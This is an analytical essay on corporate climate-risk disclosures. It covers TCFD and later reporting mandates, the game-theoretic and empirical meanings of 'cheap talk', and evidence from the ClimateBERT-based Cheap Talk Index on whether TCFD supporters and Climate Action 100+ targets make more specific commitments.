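# Cheap talk and cherry-picking in corporate climate-risk disclosures

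## Climate-risk disclosure, the TCFD and the later mandates

In climate-risk disclosures, companies publish information about how climate change and the response to it may affect their business. Since 2017, many of these disclosures have followed the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Thousands of companies have endorsed the recommendations, and several jurisdictions have since made such reporting compulsory. Researchers study whether readers get useful information when a company promises to report its climate risk or is legally required to. A lender can use a company's emissions figure, or the fact that its main factory stands on a flood plain, but can do much less with a sentence about how seriously the board takes climate change, which almost any company could print unchanged. The question also matters for AI developers, who publish their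 own documents on catastrophic risk, which some laws now require them to follow.

### Physical risk and transition risk

The TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) divides climate risk into physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk comes from the changing climate. It may be acute, as when a cyclone wrecks a plant, or chronic, as when the sea level rises or heat waves become routine. Transition risk comes from the move to a lower-carbon economy. For instance, a carbon price raises a cement maker's costs, or a cheaper battery makes an engine factory obsolete. Transition risk also includes lawsuits and lost customers.

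Investors want to know about both physical and transition risk because a company can be safe from one and badly exposed to the other. An inland coal-fired power station may face little risk from the sea but a great deal from a carbon price, and the reverse is true of a beach hotel. The two risks also tend to move in opposite directions over time. A rapid cut in emissions brings transition costs forward and limits later physical damage, while delay does the opposite. Investors therefore need to know a company's exposure to both risks to tell which of these paths would hurt it.

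The potential losses from climate change are large and very uncertain. The TCFD cited a 2015 Economist Intelligence Unit estimate that put between $4.2 trillion and $43 trillion of the world's manageable assets at risk by the end of the century. According to the estimate, the losses would come largely through weaker growth and lower returns on assets generally, so an investor might not escape them by selling shares in a few coal companies. This is one reason the TCFD wanted reports from nearly every industry.

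### The Task Force and its template

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, how the financial sector could take account of climate change. In response, the FSB set up the TCFD in December 2015, with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Of its 32 members, sixteen came from finance and eight from companies outside it, so future readers and writers of the reports drafted the template together. The FSB required any recommendations to be voluntary, to respect materiality (discussed below) and to weigh costs against benefits.

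Plenty of climate reporting existed before the TCFD, but its readers told the Task Force that they could not find the financial implications, that practice varied from firm to firm, and that companies filled space with boilerplate. Complaints about generic text therefore predate the TCFD, which set out to address them.

The final report of June 2017 sorts eleven recommended disclosures into four categories:

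- Governance covers who in the company deals with climate risk. One item is the board's oversight, and here the TCFD suggests stating how often the board or its committees hear about climate issues.
- Strategy covers the effect of climate risk on the business and its financial plans. One item is how well the company's strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less.
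- Risk management covers the company's procedures, for example how it identifies climate risks and ranks them against its other risks.
- Metrics and targets covers the measures a company uses and the goals it has set. The best-known item is its greenhouse gas emissions.

According to the FSB's project summary, *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017), more than 100 firms with a combined market value of over $3.3 trillion declared their support when the recommendations were launched, as did financial institutions responsible for $24 trillion in assets. The number of supporters later passed 2,000 companies and associations, according to the researchers Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, who have analysed supporters' annual reports.

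The Task Force disbanded in 2023, but its recommendations remain in use. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), founded in 2021 to bring together scattered reporting standards, built them into its own standards, and companies still use the TCFD format as well. Dewey (2026), in *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy*, examined 145 climate-risk reports that companies had filed in California and found that nearly all followed the TCFD format, although the state also accepts the ISSB's.

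### What the categories reveal, and what a company may leave out

Some of the four categories are more informative than others. Bingler and colleagues point out that disclosures on governance and risk management cover structure and process, while those on strategy and on metrics and targets cover the risks themselves, and that investors need the last two to work out how exposed a company is. For example, an electricity company that burns coal and one that runs wind farms may both have a board committee that discusses climate every quarter and a risk register that staff update every year, and both can truthfully describe these arrangements in the same words. But their emissions figures would differ, and so would any honest account of how a high carbon price would affect their profits.

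The division is not strict. A company can fill its strategy section with generalities, and readers can learn almost nothing about flood risk from an emissions figure. The TCFD had reason to ask about governance, since many investors want to know how a company was run when it produced its results. But a governance section alone does not show how large the risk is.

The emissions item uses three "scopes", for which the TCFD refers companies to an accounting standard called the GHG Protocol. Scope 1 emissions are a company's direct emissions, such as those from the fuel an airline burns. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys, such as the electricity for its offices. Scope 3 emissions are those of its suppliers and customers, such as the emissions from building the airline's aircraft. Scope 3 is usually the hardest to measure, because other firms hold the data. It can also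 be by far the largest, as for an oil producer, whose Scope 3 emissions include those from the petrol that motorists burn. The 2017 template asks for Scopes 1 and 2, and for Scope 3 only "if appropriate".

The materiality test gives companies further discretion. Information is material when it is important enough to affect an investor's decision about the company. In most G20 countries, companies with publicly traded shares or debt already had a legal duty to disclose material risks, including climate risks, but they had no agreed form for doing so. The TCFD recommended that companies report on governance and risk management in their annual filings regardless of materiality, but on strategy and on metrics and targets only where they judge the information material. A company that decides climate risk is immaterial to its business can therefore comply fully with the 2017 template while omitting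 the two categories that would let a reader check that decision.

The TCFD said that companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue in four high-emission groups (energy; transportation; materials and buildings; and agriculture, food and forest products) should "consider" publishing climate-related information outside their financial filings even when they judged it immaterial. About 2,250 of roughly 15,000 organisations met this threshold, and they produced over 90 percent of the Scope 1 and 2 emissions in those industries. The threshold was well targeted, but the recommendation was weak because it only asked companies to consider disclosure.

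### Endorsing, explaining and complying

Discussions of "TCFD reporting" often fail to distinguish between companies in quite different legal positions. A TCFD supporter has publicly endorsed the recommendations. The supporters at the launch agreed to help put the template into practice and to encourage others to do so, but endorsement creates no legal duty, and a supporter can publish nothing without breaking any rule. Bingler and colleagues describe support as a popular way for firms to signal to investors that they are prepared for climate change.

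A "comply or explain" rule is binding, but a company can omit information without breaching it if it explains the omission. Under the version that the UK has just adopted for listed companies, a company that leaves something out must identify the omission, give its reasons and describe any steps it is taking or plans to take to supply the information later, according to the National Law Review's *UK Replaces TCFD Climate Disclosure Rules with Broader Sustainability Reporting* (2026). The Cyprus Mail's *Britain's financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026) reports that the UK financial regulator reviewed 2025 annual reports from the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, and found that 92 percent complied with the TCFD. That figure shows that companies addressed the recommendations, but not how much a reader learns from what they wrote.

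Under a mandate, a company must publish the specified information and cannot explain its absence instead. The UK's 2013 rule requires a quantity, greenhouse gas emissions, while rules that follow the TCFD template mostly require descriptions, and a company can comply with those whether its prose is informative or not. A mandate's effect on what companies write may well depend on whether it requires quantities or descriptions.

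Evidence about one of these positions does not apply to the others, and in practice the positions overlap. A large British listed company may have been required to report its emissions since 2013, endorsed the TCFD in 2017, and come under a comply-or-explain rule in 2021 and a further mandate in 2022. If its reports improved over that decade, we cannot tell from the improvement alone which of the four was responsible. The positions also overlap in California, where a federal appeals court has paused enforcement of the state's climate-risk reporting law. Reporting is therefore voluntary for now, yet over 145 companies had filed by April 2026. Dewey judged that roughly half of them were reporting their climate risks publicly for the first time.

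### The mandates and their position in late 2026

| Rule | Date | Kind of duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emissions rule for quoted companies | 2013 | Mandate (emissions figures) | In force, and since extended to large unquoted companies |
| France, Article 173 of the energy transition law | 2016 | Mandate, notably for large financial institutions | A 2019 law has replaced its provisions for investors |
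| UK listing rule based on the TCFD | Financial years from January 2021 | Comply or explain | ISSB-based rules replace it from January 2027, still on a comply-or-explain basis |
| UK Companies Act duty based on the TCFD | 2022 | Mandate | In force, under review |
| New Zealand climate reporting law | Passed 2021, financial years from 2023 | Mandate | In force, with cuts from 164 reporting businesses to about 67 |
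| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) | 2023 | Mandate, subject to materiality | In force, narrowed in February 2026 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) climate rule | Adopted March 2024 | Mandate | Never took effect; the SEC has proposed to rescind it |

Most of these rules have been scaled back in the past two years. In January 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed making climate reporting mandatory for listed companies, using the British version of the ISSB's standard, but it dropped the idea in September. The final rules, in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), keep the "comply or explain" approach and give companies an extra year before they must address Scope 3. Respondents had objected that a mandate would burden smaller companies too much and make London a less attractive place to list, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Abandons Mandatory Climate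 Reporting For Listed Companies*. Large private companies must still report under the TCFD-based duty in the Companies Act, according to Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026). The government is now consulting on changes that could affect which companies have this duty.

The emissions rule of 2013 has fared better. It became the core of a wider scheme, Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting (SECR). The RPC (2026), the committee that scrutinises the evidence behind British regulation, describes the scheme as extending the original duty to large unquoted companies and partnerships. A statutory review in May 2026 suggested keeping the scheme with targeted amendments, according to the title of Linklaters' *UK government review of SECR suggests retaining regime with targeted amendments* (2026).

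The EU's directive remains the broadest of the group. It covers pollution, working conditions and corruption as well as climate. Under its "double materiality" test, a company reports both the risks it faces and its own effects on people and the environment. Companies must report emissions in all three scopes where these are material under that test. But the EU has cut the number of companies that must report. Since February 2026 the directive applies to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover, and firms that had not yet begun to report have two more years, according to Dewey.

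The federal mandate in the United States has never operated. The SEC adopted its rule in March 2024 by three votes to two, along party lines, and suspended it the next month after opponents went to court. The commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025, after Republicans took control, and proposed to rescind it on 29 May 2026. The proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). The rescission was still under way in October. The SEC argues that Congress allowed it to require only disclosures comparable to those listed in the securities statutes of 1933 and 1934 (Dewey, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, 2026). It also argues that the rule would cost companies and their shareholders more than the information is worth. Environmental groups quoted in AP's *SEC moves to repeal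 rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026) replied that investors would lose consistent data on financial risks.

New Zealand's government has made a similar argument about cost. It raised the threshold for listed companies to NZ$1 billion in market value and took managed investment schemes out of the regime, which removed 88 businesses. In June 2026 it announced that it would also remove nine health and life insurers, on the ground that extreme weather does not directly expose them to losses. The New Zealand Government's *Commonsense change to insurance reporting* (2026) puts the number of businesses still covered after the changes at about 67. According to interest.co.nz's *MBIE recommended against health and life insurers being excluded* (2026), officials had advised against exempting the insurers and found an "absence of evidence" that the costs of reporting were out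 of proportion to its benefits.

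## What counts as cheap talk in a climate report

Critics often dismiss climate reports as cheap talk. The phrase comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people do. There it means a message that costs its sender nothing to send, and such a message can still be informative. Researchers on climate disclosure use the phrase for a commitment that is not specific, so a statement can meet one definition without meeting the other.

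### Costless messages in game theory

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define the term as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. Sending such a message carries no direct penalty, even if it is false, and the speaker isn't bound by it afterwards. The listener can still have reason to believe it, because a lie may lead the listener to do something that hurts them both. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a post above her ability. She has every reason to tell the employer how able she is, although nothing directly penalizes a lie. If the harder job is also better paid and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and the employer learns nothing from asking.

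Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the theory for them in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender would like the receiver to act as if the fact were slightly different. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the fact falls in.

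Suppose a company's readiness for a carbon price is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A lender wants to match the size of its loan to the true number. The company wants the loan that would suit a number 0.1 higher, but no more than that, because it could not repay a much larger loan. An exact figure from the company would not be credible, because the lender would expect the company to add 0.1 and would subtract it. The company would then add 0.2, and so on.

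Now suppose that the company says only "low" or "high", and that the lender takes "low" to mean below 0.3. On hearing "low" the lender assumes the midpoint, 0.15, and on hearing "high" it assumes 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like the lender to assume 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Every company below 0.3 does better by saying "low", and every company above it does better by saying "high". Companies therefore have no reason to misreport, because the only way to exaggerate is to say "high" instead of "low", and that would raise the lender's estimate too far.

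The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the company can convey. It can make at most three ranges credible with a bias of 0.05 and at most two with a bias of 0.1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. In this theory, a vague message can therefore still be informative, because a somewhat biased company can be believed only if it is vague.

Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, even between parties with identical interests, in which receivers ignore the messages and senders have no reason to make them informative. Babbling is the only possible outcome when every sender wants the same response whatever the truth. Many companies are close to that position. An electricity company that burns coal and one that runs wind farms both want to borrow at low rates and have a good reputation. Costless statements can separate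 them only if the coal burner has some reason not to pass for the wind company, such as a fear that investors who feel misled will sell or sue.

Sobel also describes messages that are not cheap talk, including costly signals and verifiable information. A costly signal works only if it is less of a burden for a sender who has the desirable quality than for one who lacks it. A loan whose interest rate rises if the borrower misses an emissions target could serve as one, because a company that expects to meet the target gives up much less by accepting the clause than one that expects to miss it. Verifiable information is information a sender can provide only if it is true. A well-audited emissions figure comes close to this.

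Farrell and Rabin call a commitment "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. Suppose a haulage firm tells a charging company that it will buy electric lorries next year. Once the charging company has installed chargers at the firm's depots, electric lorries may well be the cheaper choice, so the firm has reason to keep its promise. If the firm makes the same promise to a bank to get a lower fixed interest rate on a loan, it loses its reason to buy the lorries once the bank signs.

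### The narrower meaning in the climate studies

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues introduced the Cheap Talk Index in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (2024). The index is the share of a report's climate commitments that are not specific. A commitment here is a statement that the company is taking or will take some action. Bingler and colleagues describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable" in an article for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. A quantity, date, baseline or named action gives an outsider something to check.

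This definition leaves out both the cost of the message and the interests of the two sides. A promise to reach net zero emissions by 2050 is specific, but a game theorist would consider it a good example of cheap talk, because it costs nothing to print and most of the executives who sign it will have retired by the time anyone can test it. A vague sentence in an annual report, however, carries some cost, because companies are legally liable for what these reports say. Bingler and colleagues chose to study annual reports instead of sustainability reports partly because this liability gives companies a stronger incentive to be accurate.

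Cheap talk, as the climate studies define it, also differs from three other faults that critics find in climate reports. A lie is a statement that its author believes to be false. Generic text is text that most companies could publish unchanged, and it may not include a commitment. For example, "Climate change may affect our business" is generic, but the index excludes it because it contains no commitment. A broken promise depends on what the company does later, so readers cannot identify one from the report alone. Four invented commitments illustrate these differences.

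| Commitment | What the company then does | Label under the index |
|---|---|---|
| "We are working to make our factories cleaner." | Replaces its coal boilers and halves its emissions | Cheap talk |
| "We are committed to playing our part in the low-carbon transition." | Nothing | Cheap talk |
| "We will cut Scope 1 emissions by 30 percent from their 2020 level by 2025." | Cuts them by 32 percent | Specific |
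| "All our delivery vans will be electric by the end of 2025." | Replaces four vans in ten by then | Specific |

A report made up of these four commitments would score 0.5. Someone who judged the company by its conduct would instead group the cleaner factories with the 30 percent cut, and the low-carbon transition with the vans. The promise about the vans is the only one an outsider can show the company broke, and only because its wording was specific. That promise was a lie if the company never intended to buy the vans, but not if the manufacturer went bankrupt halfway through the order. The sentence about the low-carbon transition may also have been a lie, if the board had already decided to do nothing, but nobody could prove it because almost any conduct is compatible with "playing our part".

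Specific wording is valuable because others can correct the company if it is wrong. A low score on the index suggests that readers will be able to check whether the company kept its word, but it does not show that the company did.

### How ClimateBERT sorts a report

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index. This was too much text to label by hand, so they used ClimateBERT, a language model they had built for the purpose. Keyword searches are less suited to the task because the wording of climate text varies a good deal between sources, and there is evidence that companies adjust their language once they know software will read it.

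They started from DistilRoBERTa, a small model that had already learned general English from web pages. According to the presentation by Bingler and colleagues, they then trained it further on about two million paragraphs on climate: roughly a million from news articles, 530,000 from research abstracts and 490,000 from company reports. This taught the model how people write about climate. To teach it to recognise features such as commitments, they trained separate versions, called classifiers, on paragraphs that people had labelled by hand. These sets are small. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,300 training paragraphs for recognising climate text, 1,300 for recognising commitments and 1,000 for telling specific paragraphs from non-specific ones.

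To score a report, the classifiers sort its paragraphs in three steps:

1. Is the paragraph about climate? A paragraph on the pension deficit drops out here.
2. Does it describe a climate commitment or action? A warning that drought may raise the price of cotton is about climate, but the company is not undertaking to do anything, so it drops out here.
3. Is it specific? "We will install solar panels at all twelve of our warehouses by 2027" is specific, and "we are expanding our use of renewable energy" is not.

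The index for a company in a given year is then:

**Cheap Talk Index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments**

The classifiers label each paragraph as a whole. Their developers trained them on paragraphs and warn that they may not perform well on single sentences, both in ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-detector* and in the cards for the commitment and specificity classifiers. Five vague promises therefore count once if the company puts them in one paragraph, and five times if it gives each its own. A paragraph with one number and a lot of padding still gets only one label.

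The line between specific and non-specific is also less obvious than the examples suggest. Kurfalı and colleagues gave the same labelling tasks to nine open language models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. Given five worked examples, the best scored 0.79 on specificity and 0.71 on commitments, where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. These scores do not measure the accuracy of ClimateBERT, whose developers trained it on the labelled paragraphs, and newer models would probably do better. Still, capable models' labels differ from the human ones often enough that I suspect some of the paragraphs are hard to classify.

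If the specificity classifier mislabels a fifth of vague commitments as specific and a fifth of specific ones as vague, a report whose true share of vague commitments is 0.8 would score 0.68, and one whose true share is 0.2 would score 0.32. The gap between them would fall from 0.6 to 0.36. Random errors therefore tend to shrink differences between companies rather than create them. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create false differences, for example if the classifier did worse on the prose of banks than on that of cement makers.

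### Dilution and other limits of the index

Because the index is a share, it can rise even when a report loses no specific information. A report with 55 vague and 45 specific commitment paragraphs scores 0.55. If a new reporting standard then requires the company to describe its climate policies, and it adds 20 vague paragraphs to do so, the score worsens to 75/120, or 0.625, even though readers can still check the same 45 specific paragraphs.

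The company can also lower its score without disclosing anything new. If it deletes 20 of its original 55 vague paragraphs, it scores 35/80, or about 0.44. A company that makes no commitments has no score, since the formula would divide by zero, and one that makes only two can move from 0.5 to 0.67 by adding one vague paragraph. Anyone who uses the index to judge a rule should therefore also look at the number of specific commitments. This applies particularly to the EU's CSRD, under which the index has risen.

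Counting commitments can sometimes rule out dilution, in which companies add vague commitments without dropping specific ones. Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments rose by nearly 20 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the amount of non-specific ones rose by almost 80 percent. If both figures are counts, specific commitments fell if more than about a quarter of all commitments were vague in 2010. For example, if 50 of every 100 commitments were vague at the start, the vague ones would have risen to about 90 and the specific ones would have fallen from 50 to about 30.

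A precise statement can still be irrelevant. "In March we replaced 412 light bulbs at head office" has a date, a quantity and a place, but it is useless to a lender who wants to know about a steelworks. A precise figure can also be false, and the classifier cannot check whether it is true. A company that learned how the index works could improve its score by putting a number in every paragraph, much as companies already adjust their wording for other software.

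Vagueness may be a sign of caution. A company that does not know when its national grid will stop burning gas cannot honestly give a date for eliminating its Scope 2 emissions. Its lawyers may also remove a target because shareholders could sue if the company misses it. Legal liability makes annual reports more accurate, but it may also make them less specific. *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023) treats legal hedging separately, with a list of hedging phrases alongside measures of sentiment, commitment and specificity. That distinction is sensible, but the formula that combines the four measures is based on a regression fitted to just ten expert-labelled examples, far too few to show how much weight hedging deserves.

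### Talk, cost and conduct

To learn whether companies do what they write, researchers need evidence from outside the text. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applies classifiers for commitment, specificity and the ambition of targets to the reports of 828 US-listed firms, and links the results to the firms' emissions. Bingler and colleagues also compared their index with emissions and with news of environmental incidents. But even a good match between words and emissions doesn't show whether the words were costly to say, which is the test for cheap talk in game theory.

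In *Measuring climate credibility*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) measured climate talk by how often executives used climate-related word pairs in earnings calls, where managers discuss results with analysts. They used this measure instead of the Cheap Talk Index. They divided each company's emissions growth by its climate talk in the previous year, so a high score means emissions rose a lot relative to how much the company had talked. They then tested whether companies with high scores borrowed less from banks, as they might to avoid the banks' scrutiny. The data cover 2,707 public companies from 2010 to 2021.

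The results of Chortareas and colleagues give little reason to think that a company changes its borrowing when its talk and emissions diverge. Within the same industry, companies with higher scores had a lower share of bank debt, but the effect was small, about 0.4 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation rise in the score, against an average share of 34 percent. When the researchers used the same observations to compare each company with itself over time, the estimate fell by about four fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The score also did not predict a company's debt a year later. The pattern within industries seems to reflect lasting differences between companies.

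Their objection to treating such scores as a test of sincerity does not depend on that result. To call talk a costly signal, a researcher would have to know what the company promised, that the promise cost well-prepared companies less than others, and that the others could not easily copy it. A count of climate words cannot show any of this, because an executive who mentions carbon prices may be making a promise, describing a risk or answering an analyst's question. Emissions data are not enough either, because a company can lower its reported emissions by selling a dirty factory, and a growing company can emit more in total while becoming cleaner per unit of output. Chortareas and colleagues also found no detectable link between the amount of climate talk in executives' prepared remarks and the change in emissions over the next one, two or three years.

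Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Cheap Talk Index, because ClimateBERT is meant to separate commitments from other mentions of climate. The part about cost still applies. A number and a date make a promise easier to check, but they don't ensure that anybody will check it or that the company will suffer if it falls short.

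## Whether TCFD supporters made vaguer commitments

Bingler and colleagues built the Cheap Talk Index to find out whether companies that take part in climate initiatives make more specific commitments. TCFD supporters' commitments were slightly vaguer on average than those of other companies, although the researchers had expected them to be more specific. Companies under pressure from a large investor coalition made slightly more specific commitments. Both results come from comparisons between companies that already differed in other ways.

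### The trend from 2010 to 2020

The sample is the 1,543 companies in the MSCI World index in January 2021, with their reports traced back to 2010. Bingler and colleagues report that, compared with 2010, climate commitments rose by nearly 20 percent and cheap talk by almost 80 percent. The 80 percent figure measures growth, so it doesn't mean that four in five commitments are vague.

It is less clear whether the 80 percent rise was in the number of vague commitments or in their ratio to specific ones. Bingler and colleagues describe a rise in vague commitments "compared with" specific ones, which suggests the ratio. If companies started with 50 of each, the first reading means that 75 percent of commitments were vague by 2020. The second means that there were 1.8 vague commitments for every specific one, so 64 percent were vague.

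For financial companies, whether commitments became vaguer depends on which reading is used. Their commitments rose by more than 150 percent and their cheap talk by more than 60 percent. If they again start with 50 vague and 50 specific commitments, the first reading gives 80 vague commitments out of 250, so banks and insurers would have become much more specific. The ratio reading gives about 154 out of 250, so they would have become vaguer overall, even though their specific commitments had nearly doubled.

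On either reading, the trend covers supporters and non-supporters together and starts seven years before the TCFD published its recommendations. Researchers have to compare the two groups to learn anything about endorsement.

### Three routes to specific commitments

Bingler and colleagues chose three initiatives that might make companies more specific in different ways.

Endorsing the TCFD could work as a signal. A company that promises in advance to disclose its risks may reassure investors and raise money more cheaply, which gives it a reason to keep the promise. But the signal is weak because endorsing is easy, and a company with nothing to disclose can do it too.

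The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) provides an outside check on whether a company's emissions targets are in line with climate science, so a company with a serious plan can use SBTi approval to distinguish itself from companies making empty promises. Bingler and colleagues count a company as taking this route once it publicly announces that it will set a verified target, which can happen before the SBTi has approved anything.

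Climate Action 100+ is a coalition that began in December 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700 by 2023 (Hastreiter 2026, *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*). It assigns a group of investors to each company on its list to press for emissions targets, board oversight of climate risk, and disclosure in line with the TCFD. The listed companies, which did not apply to join and cannot opt out, therefore face demands for the same kind of report that TCFD supporters have volunteered to write.

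### The estimates

To compare companies, Bingler and colleagues used a panel regression, a statistical model fitted to many companies over several years. With financial controls, it has 11,044 observations, each of them one company in one year:

**Cheap Talk Index = 0.039 × TCFD supporter − 0.036 × Climate Action 100+ target + 0.001 × science-based target + financial controls + country effect + sector-year effect + error**

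Each of the three initiative variables is 1 if the company takes part that year and 0 otherwise. The country effect adjusts for how vague companies from one country usually are, and the sector-year effect does the same for companies in one sector in one year. The model thus compares a Japanese carmaker that endorsed the TCFD with other carmakers in the same year, after adjusting for the usual vagueness of Japanese companies. It has no company effect, so it does not compare the carmaker with itself before it endorsed.

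Each coefficient multiplied by 100 is the difference in the number of vague paragraphs per 100 commitment paragraphs. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.

| Initiative | 2010–2020 | 2010–2020, status a year earlier | 2017–2020 | 2017–2020, status a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD supporter | +3.9 (0.02) | +2.5 (0.06) | +2.5 (0.08) | +1.3 (0.31) |
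| Climate Action 100+ target | −3.6 (0.003) | −4.0 (<0.001) | −4.1 (0.001) | −4.6 (<0.001) |
| Science-based target | +0.1 (0.94) | −0.3 (0.79) | +0.1 (0.95) | −0.4 (0.74) |

The differences are small. A supporter with 100 commitment paragraphs would have about four more vague ones than a similar non-supporter. The SBTi coefficients are all close to zero, so they don't support the report in IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that SBTi membership was associated with more cheap talk.

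The TCFD result is also weaker for 2017–2020, the only years in the sample when companies could endorse the recommendations. None of the reports for 2010 to 2016 came from supporters, but they still affect the full-sample estimate because they help set each country's usual level of vagueness. If reports became vaguer over the decade in countries where many companies later endorsed, the regression would attribute part of that national change to endorsement. The 2017–2020 estimate is less exposed to this problem, and it is only 2.5 paragraphs per 100, with a p-value above the usual 0.05 cut-off. When Bingler and colleagues used the company's status a year earlier, that estimate fell to 1.3.

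They conclude that support for the TCFD is "not at all or even positively associated" with cheap talk, which is a fair summary. There is only weak evidence that supporters were vaguer, but fairly good evidence that they were not much more specific. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2017–2020, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.3 fewer vague paragraphs per 100 to 5.4 more. An investor who wants companies with specific commitments therefore gains little by looking for TCFD supporters, whatever the reason for the pattern.

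The presentation by Bingler and colleagues also has a column headed "Mandatory", in which the TCFD coefficient more than doubles to 0.085. This increase does not establish an effect of compulsory reporting. The presentation does not define the heading, and the column can hardly be limited to companies under a mandate, because it keeps 10,543 of the 11,044 observations and few countries required climate reporting in the 2010s. The column also leaves out the country effects, perhaps because the researchers added a variable for countries with compulsory reporting, which would overlap with those effects. Without country effects, the coefficient may be larger only because companies in some countries both endorse the TCFD more often and write more vaguely.

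The column's estimates for endorsement are therefore evidence only about voluntary disclosure. Bingler and colleagues nonetheless wrote in their article for the Principles for Responsible Investment that "voluntary or mandatory" TCFD disclosures would be too imprecise for investors without further rules and guidance.

Errors in the classifier add more uncertainty. Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) retested ClimateBERT on the labelled paragraphs for both tasks behind the index in *Climate-ModernBERT*. Leippold, a co-author, helped create the index. ClimateBERT scored 0.71 on commitments and 0.68 on specificity, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's newer models did little better. Among those trained on climate text and fully adapted to the task, the best scored about 0.72 on specificity.

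If the classifier randomly mislabels a fifth of paragraphs in each direction, a measured gap of 3.9 paragraphs would mean a true gap of about 6.5. But a slight bias in the classifier could also produce a gap this small. For example, supporters may use more of the TCFD's vocabulary, and the classifier might be more likely to label paragraphs that contain it as vague.

### Why supporters may differ from other companies

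In their 2022 working paper, Bingler and colleagues wrote that initiatives based on investor engagement "effectively reduce cheap talk". In the abstract of the published article, they wrote more carefully that engagement "is associated with less cheap talk" and voluntary disclosure with more. The later wording is right, because companies choose whether to endorse the TCFD.

*Determinants and Consequences of Endorsement for the Task Force on Climate-Related Financial* (Ishida, Ito and Kochiyama, 2023) examines which Japanese listed companies outside finance endorsed the TCFD between 2018 and 2020. Japan is a useful case because it had 436 of the world's 2,301 supporters in July 2021, more than any other country. Supporters tended to be larger and to come from environmentally sensitive industries. They also had better environmental performance, more outside directors and fewer "stable" shareholders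 (friendly long-term owners who rarely sell). Ishida and colleagues infer that companies endorse because it suits their needs, and not merely for appearance. Even if that is right, a company can have good reasons to endorse and still write vague commitments afterwards.

The regression by Bingler and colleagues controls for sector and financial characteristics, but not for environmental performance or board composition. If cleaner companies both endorse the TCFD more often and write more specifically, omitting environmental performance would lead the regression to understate the vagueness associated with endorsement.

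Other omitted variables could exaggerate the link between TCFD support and vague commitments. Bingler and colleagues found in a separate regression that companies with more negative news about environmental incidents had a higher share of vague commitments. If bad publicity also leads companies to endorse the TCFD, supporters would have a higher share of vague commitments even if endorsement changed nothing in their reports.

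Endorsement might also raise the index through dilution, if companies add vague commitments without removing specific ones. For a company with 50 vague and 50 specific commitment paragraphs, eight or nine more vague ones would raise the score by 0.039. Hejrani's *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* compared how American supporters' and non-supporters' annual reports changed after 2017. Supporters added more on governance, strategy and risk management, but the difference on metrics was not significant. This pattern fits the dilution explanation. Hejrani suggests that earlier standards and US rules already covered much of the information on metrics.

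This study measured the amount of climate text, not how specific it was, so it cannot confirm that supporters diluted their commitments. It does give some reason to think the added text was informative. When supporters increased their climate disclosure, their shares tended to do better than expected in the three days around the filing, and Hejrani found no such link for non-supporters. But annual reports also contain other news, and companies that expand their climate sections may have had a good year for unrelated reasons.

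### How Climate Action 100+ chose its targets

The result for Climate Action 100+ is more stable across the regressions, and companies could not add themselves to its list. But the investors who drew up the list did not choose companies at random.

Hastreiter describes how the coalition selected companies in two rounds. In December 2017 it chose the 100 listed companies with the highest emissions in a 2015 database. In June 2018 it added 61 "Plus" companies, such as Walmart and BMW, without publishing a clear criterion. Investors told Hastreiter in interviews that they had considered a company's strategic importance and the balance between regions, and some called the choice part of the "art of engagement". The investors may have picked companies they expected to cooperate, and such companies might have become more specific without any pressure.

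The first 100 companies are a better test. Emissions estimates for 2015 were so uncertain that only 46 of Hastreiter's Climate Action 100+ companies appear in the top 100 of another database, and 23 are outside its top 300. Which large emitters made the list therefore depended a good deal on luck. Hastreiter argues that this makes selection close to random with respect to a company's willingness to cut emissions. The argument is weaker for reporting, as Hastreiter acknowledges, because large companies can afford bigger reporting departments.

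The regression by Bingler and colleagues hints at this problem. Climate Action 100+ companies had 6.3 fewer vague paragraphs per 100 than other companies before the researchers added financial controls, and 3.6 fewer afterwards. The gap may have narrowed partly because the second regression lost about 1,900 observations with missing data, but some of the change probably reflects the companies' size and finances.

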